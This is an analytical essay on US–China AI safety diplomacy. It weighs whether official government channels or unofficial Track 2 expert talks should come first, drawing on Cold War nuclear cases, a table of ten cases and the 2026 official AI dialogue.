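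In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. For example, he thinks Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

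Experts could pass on such a technique before any official talks, but Sheehan would use Track 2 only for the less sensitive exchanges and official talks for the more sensitive ones. A professor, for example, has no authority to tell Beijing how American testers find out whether a model can design a new pathogen. Sheehan would end the official talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for access to chips, because he doubts that a government would do serious safety work as a favour to a rival.

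MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) apply the same idea to the Lima statement in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They think the governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, while each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. That may be right, but Sullivan recalled more than a year of difficult negotiation over the statement. A government can restrain itself without any channel, but it needs an official one to tell a rival about its restraint in words the rival can hold it to.

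### Whether anyone believes the experts

Suppose a professor at Tsinghua tells an American colleague that China would accept limits on AI agents that can hack. The American can't tell whether a ministry sent the message or the idea is the professor's own. If Beijing had privately confirmed that it knew about the talks and would read the results, the American would at least know that a reply might reach somebody in authority. This is the best argument for asking both governments for such a confirmation.

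Past cases partly support the view that an official channel must come first. In December 1962 Khrushchev treated the Pugwash scientists' "black boxes" as an idea that Washington had accepted, and Kennedy had to correct him later that month. Six decades later the White House used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how military talks with China might resume, and the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2023 to restart them.

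The American scientists who took seismometers to Kazakhstan signed their agreement about six weeks before the Soviet leadership formally approved it, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to help. They relied on Velikhov, whose closeness to Gorbachev was probably better evidence of Soviet support than a diplomatic message. Confirmation from one government, through someone the Americans had reason to trust, was enough to start the work.

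Experts can also check some things for themselves. Sheehan points out that American officials can't simply accept a Chinese assurance that Beijing takes a danger seriously, but that during a long discussion it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. He is describing official talks, but scientists can judge each other's knowledge in the same way. A colleague's expertise doesn't show whether that colleague's government will accept a proposal, so scientists need some word from the government about that.

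A government can follow a dialogue without acting on it. The US Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for almost all of the nuclear dialogue, and serving Chinese officers attended, so both governments were plainly following it. The Americans thought they learned a great deal, but China still refused official talks. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that governments also knew about the 2023 meetings in Geneva between AI company staff and Chinese experts. Those meetings led to no known agreement.

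Confirmation may also make participants more guarded. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who attended the Thailand talks, told DefenseScoop that the point of Track 2 was "open and candid discussions" that countries might not be able to have officially. Those who know that a ministry has approved their meeting may start defending the ministry's position. A government could limit this problem by telling its experts that it will read their conclusions, without approving the agenda or endorsing anyone's remarks.

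### The case for sending experts ahead

The best argument for starting with unofficial talks is that official talks work better after experts have done the slow preparation. Sun and Zhang recommend that Track 2 groups meet before an official round to reach a preliminary consensus, or at least establish where the two sides differ. The groups would meet again afterwards to review what the officials discussed and help put it into practice. Sun and Zhang think scholars and engineers are less likely than officials to drift from the technology into politics.

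Preparation takes a long time, as the nuclear experts found when working on their basic concepts. Experts who start early also get to know people officials may later want in their delegations. Some of their definitions will go out of date as the technology changes, but a group that already works well together can revise them faster than strangers could write new ones.

The 2024 Geneva meeting is the best evidence against expecting too much from expert dialogue. American and Chinese experts had been meeting for more than four years, yet the official session turned into an argument about export controls. Either the officials didn't use what the experts had learned, or the disagreement was one that expert work, such as a glossary, couldn't have prepared them for.

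Unofficial talks can also continue when governments stop speaking. Xiao and colleagues write that expert talks on AI "continued quietly" despite growing tension, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group met throughout the two years after Geneva. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) recommends Track 2 talks as one way to reduce nuclear risk while the United States and China have no arms control agreement.

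The nuclear dialogue also shows the limits of this resilience, since expert talks last only as long as both governments tolerate them and someone funds them. Until 2018 the Chinese side rarely cancelled or postponed a round. The number of senior Chinese participants then fell sharply as relations worsened, and much of the funding disappeared.

Most published positions don't require either official or unofficial talks to come first. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of official AI talks, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reports. The fuller quotation in *Panelists*, a report by the journalist Zhao Huanxin (2026), shows that Zhao Hai asked for "government-to-government and people-to-people talks", without saying that either should come first.

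After the Geneva session, Xu argued in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that official and unofficial talks should run together. Xu wrote that official talks didn't make unofficial ones less important, that diplomacy may be too slow for AI, and that scientists and companies could help keep the official agenda up to date. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) also lists official military talks, a leaders' summit and more technical unofficial dialogues side by side.

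China-US Focus went further than either when it predicted in 2024 that unofficial talks on military AI would remain the most productive. That prediction is about which talks achieve the most, and it would hold whichever track came first. Brookings, whose experts had started earliest, wrote just before Geneva that official and unofficial talks could "inform one another".

### Ten cases and their other explanations

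The table gives the order of events in each case and another possible reason for the result.

| Case | Which came first | Result | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash "black boxes", 1962 | Official talks on test detection | Khrushchev offered three sites, but talks stalled in 1963 | The two sides disagreed about foreign inspectors |
| Kissinger–Dobrynin talks, 1969 | An authorised backchannel, before formal arms talks | Arms agreements in 1972 | Both leaders already wanted a deal |
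| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986 | A private agreement, with no test-ban negotiations | Official joint measurements in 1988 | Gorbachev already wanted a test ban |
| US–China nuclear dialogue, 2004 | Unofficial talks | No official nuclear talks by 2019 | China wanted to keep its arsenal secret |
| Brookings–Tsinghua AI talks, 2019 | Unofficial talks | A shared principle on nuclear weapons, which the presidents affirmed in 2024 | Officials negotiated it separately |
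| Restart of US–China military talks, 2023 | Track 2 soundings, after China cut off official talks | The presidents agreed to restart them that November | Both presidents wanted steadier relations |
| Company meetings in Geneva, 2023 | Unofficial talks, with governments informed | No known agreement | Secrecy may hide smaller results |
| AI scientists' dialogue (IDAIS), 2023 | Unofficial talks | Similar wording at CnAISDA's launch in 2025 | Its Chinese members already held similar views |
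| Official AI session in Geneva, 2024 | A decision by the presidents, after years of expert talks | No second round | Export controls and a change of president |
| Official AI dialogue, 2026 | A decision by the presidents, after years of expert talks | Agreement in September on an incident channel | Alarm at a new AI model |

These cases show that either an official channel or unofficial talks between experts can come first. But most of them are well known, and unofficial talks that led nowhere rarely become well known, so the list can't be used to estimate how often experts succeed.

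The 2024 nuclear statement has several possible explanations. The introduction to a public Brookings webinar (2025) on its dialogue with Tsinghua described human control of nuclear launches as an area of agreement that emerged in those talks, and said the organisers were "proud to say" the two presidents had endorsed the principle. But other experts were working on the same question. According to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), specialists from the five official nuclear powers met four times between 2022 and 2024 to discuss subjects that included AI in nuclear command systems. The organisers of those meetings also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors.

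Officials in Washington and Beijing could therefore have heard the idea from at least two groups of experts, as well as from each other. This makes it more likely that experts had some influence, but harder to credit any one dialogue. The presidents might also have made the same statement without any of these dialogues.

MacCarthy and Schonander explain the 2026 dialogue by pointing to alarm at a new AI model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic set up a project to help organisations use Mythos to protect their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. This gave Beijing its own reason to ask Washington about advanced models. AI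 Safety in China reported that a May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks were growing.

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. That announcement and Trump's already planned visit to Beijing explain why the leaders acted that spring better than the experts' work does, since the experts had been meeting since 2019. The experts may have had more influence on the agenda. For example, Xiao Qian had proposed communication about AI incidents before the governments agreed to create a channel for it.

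### What makes an official channel credible

An official channel needs a mandate from the two countries' leaders, because officials who think their leader doesn't care will avoid taking risks for it. A mandate is stronger when it comes with a date. Trump and Xi agreed in May to resume AI talks, and Hass noted in a discussion with Edelman that because the two leaders expected to meet again in September, they had created an expectation of some progress by then. The mandate must also reach the officials who do the work. At the January panel in Davos, Allison said that officials one or two levels below the leaders should be in "continuous, candid, private conversations", and cited the channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi as an example.

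The 2024 Geneva talks had a mandate from both presidents but ended after one round. China sent officials from several agencies, so Chinese indifference was not the reason the talks failed.

The channel also needs people who understand the technology, although writers disagree about whether the Geneva talks had them. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American delegation as technical experts facing Chinese political officials. The Asia Society blames American generalists for the talks' short life. Both descriptions can fit Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who specialised in technology policy. They were more technical than the diplomat who led the Chinese side, but neither ran an office that tests AI models.

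The Asia Society divides governing advanced AI into five tasks: evaluating models, reviewing security, judging the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting political approval. No American agency does all five, so any delegation has to include people from several. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want each side to send both senior officials and specialists. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders, to the first meeting. Washington would then need to send someone of equal rank. But if the two politicians met without engineers, they could agree on wording that neither of them understood.

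Both sides also have to know beforehand what they are meeting to discuss, and in Geneva they didn't. The Americans had come to talk about extreme risks, but according to China-US Focus, the Chinese proposed considering joint AI research projects.

This had improved only a little by September 2026. Xiao wrote that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the new dialogue, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. According to the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster China Central Television had published two principles for the talks: the governments should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should show that its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict AI models.

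Americans disagree among themselves as well. Chris McGuire would like agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even shared norms too ambitious for the first stage, and want specialists to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. They would keep export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Chinese officials would need to prepare very differently for these two kinds of talks.

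Finally, an official channel has to work when relations are bad. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 and refused an American call on the defence telephone link in February 2023. Both channels were official, but neither was available when officials had most reason to use it.

Xiao suggests starting with named contact points for AI emergencies in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a formal crisis channel. She also thinks official talks would go better if neither government announced new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. In November 2026, the US tightened controls on AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit. The summit still went ahead, which is mildly encouraging, but a planned meeting between two presidents is much easier to protect from such disputes than an unplanned call about an AI accident.

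By early December the new dialogue had a mandate from both leaders, but neither government had named a technical delegation or published a detailed agenda, and the incident channel had not been tested in an emergency. If American and Chinese experts had waited since 2019 for an official channel that met all four conditions, they would still not have met.
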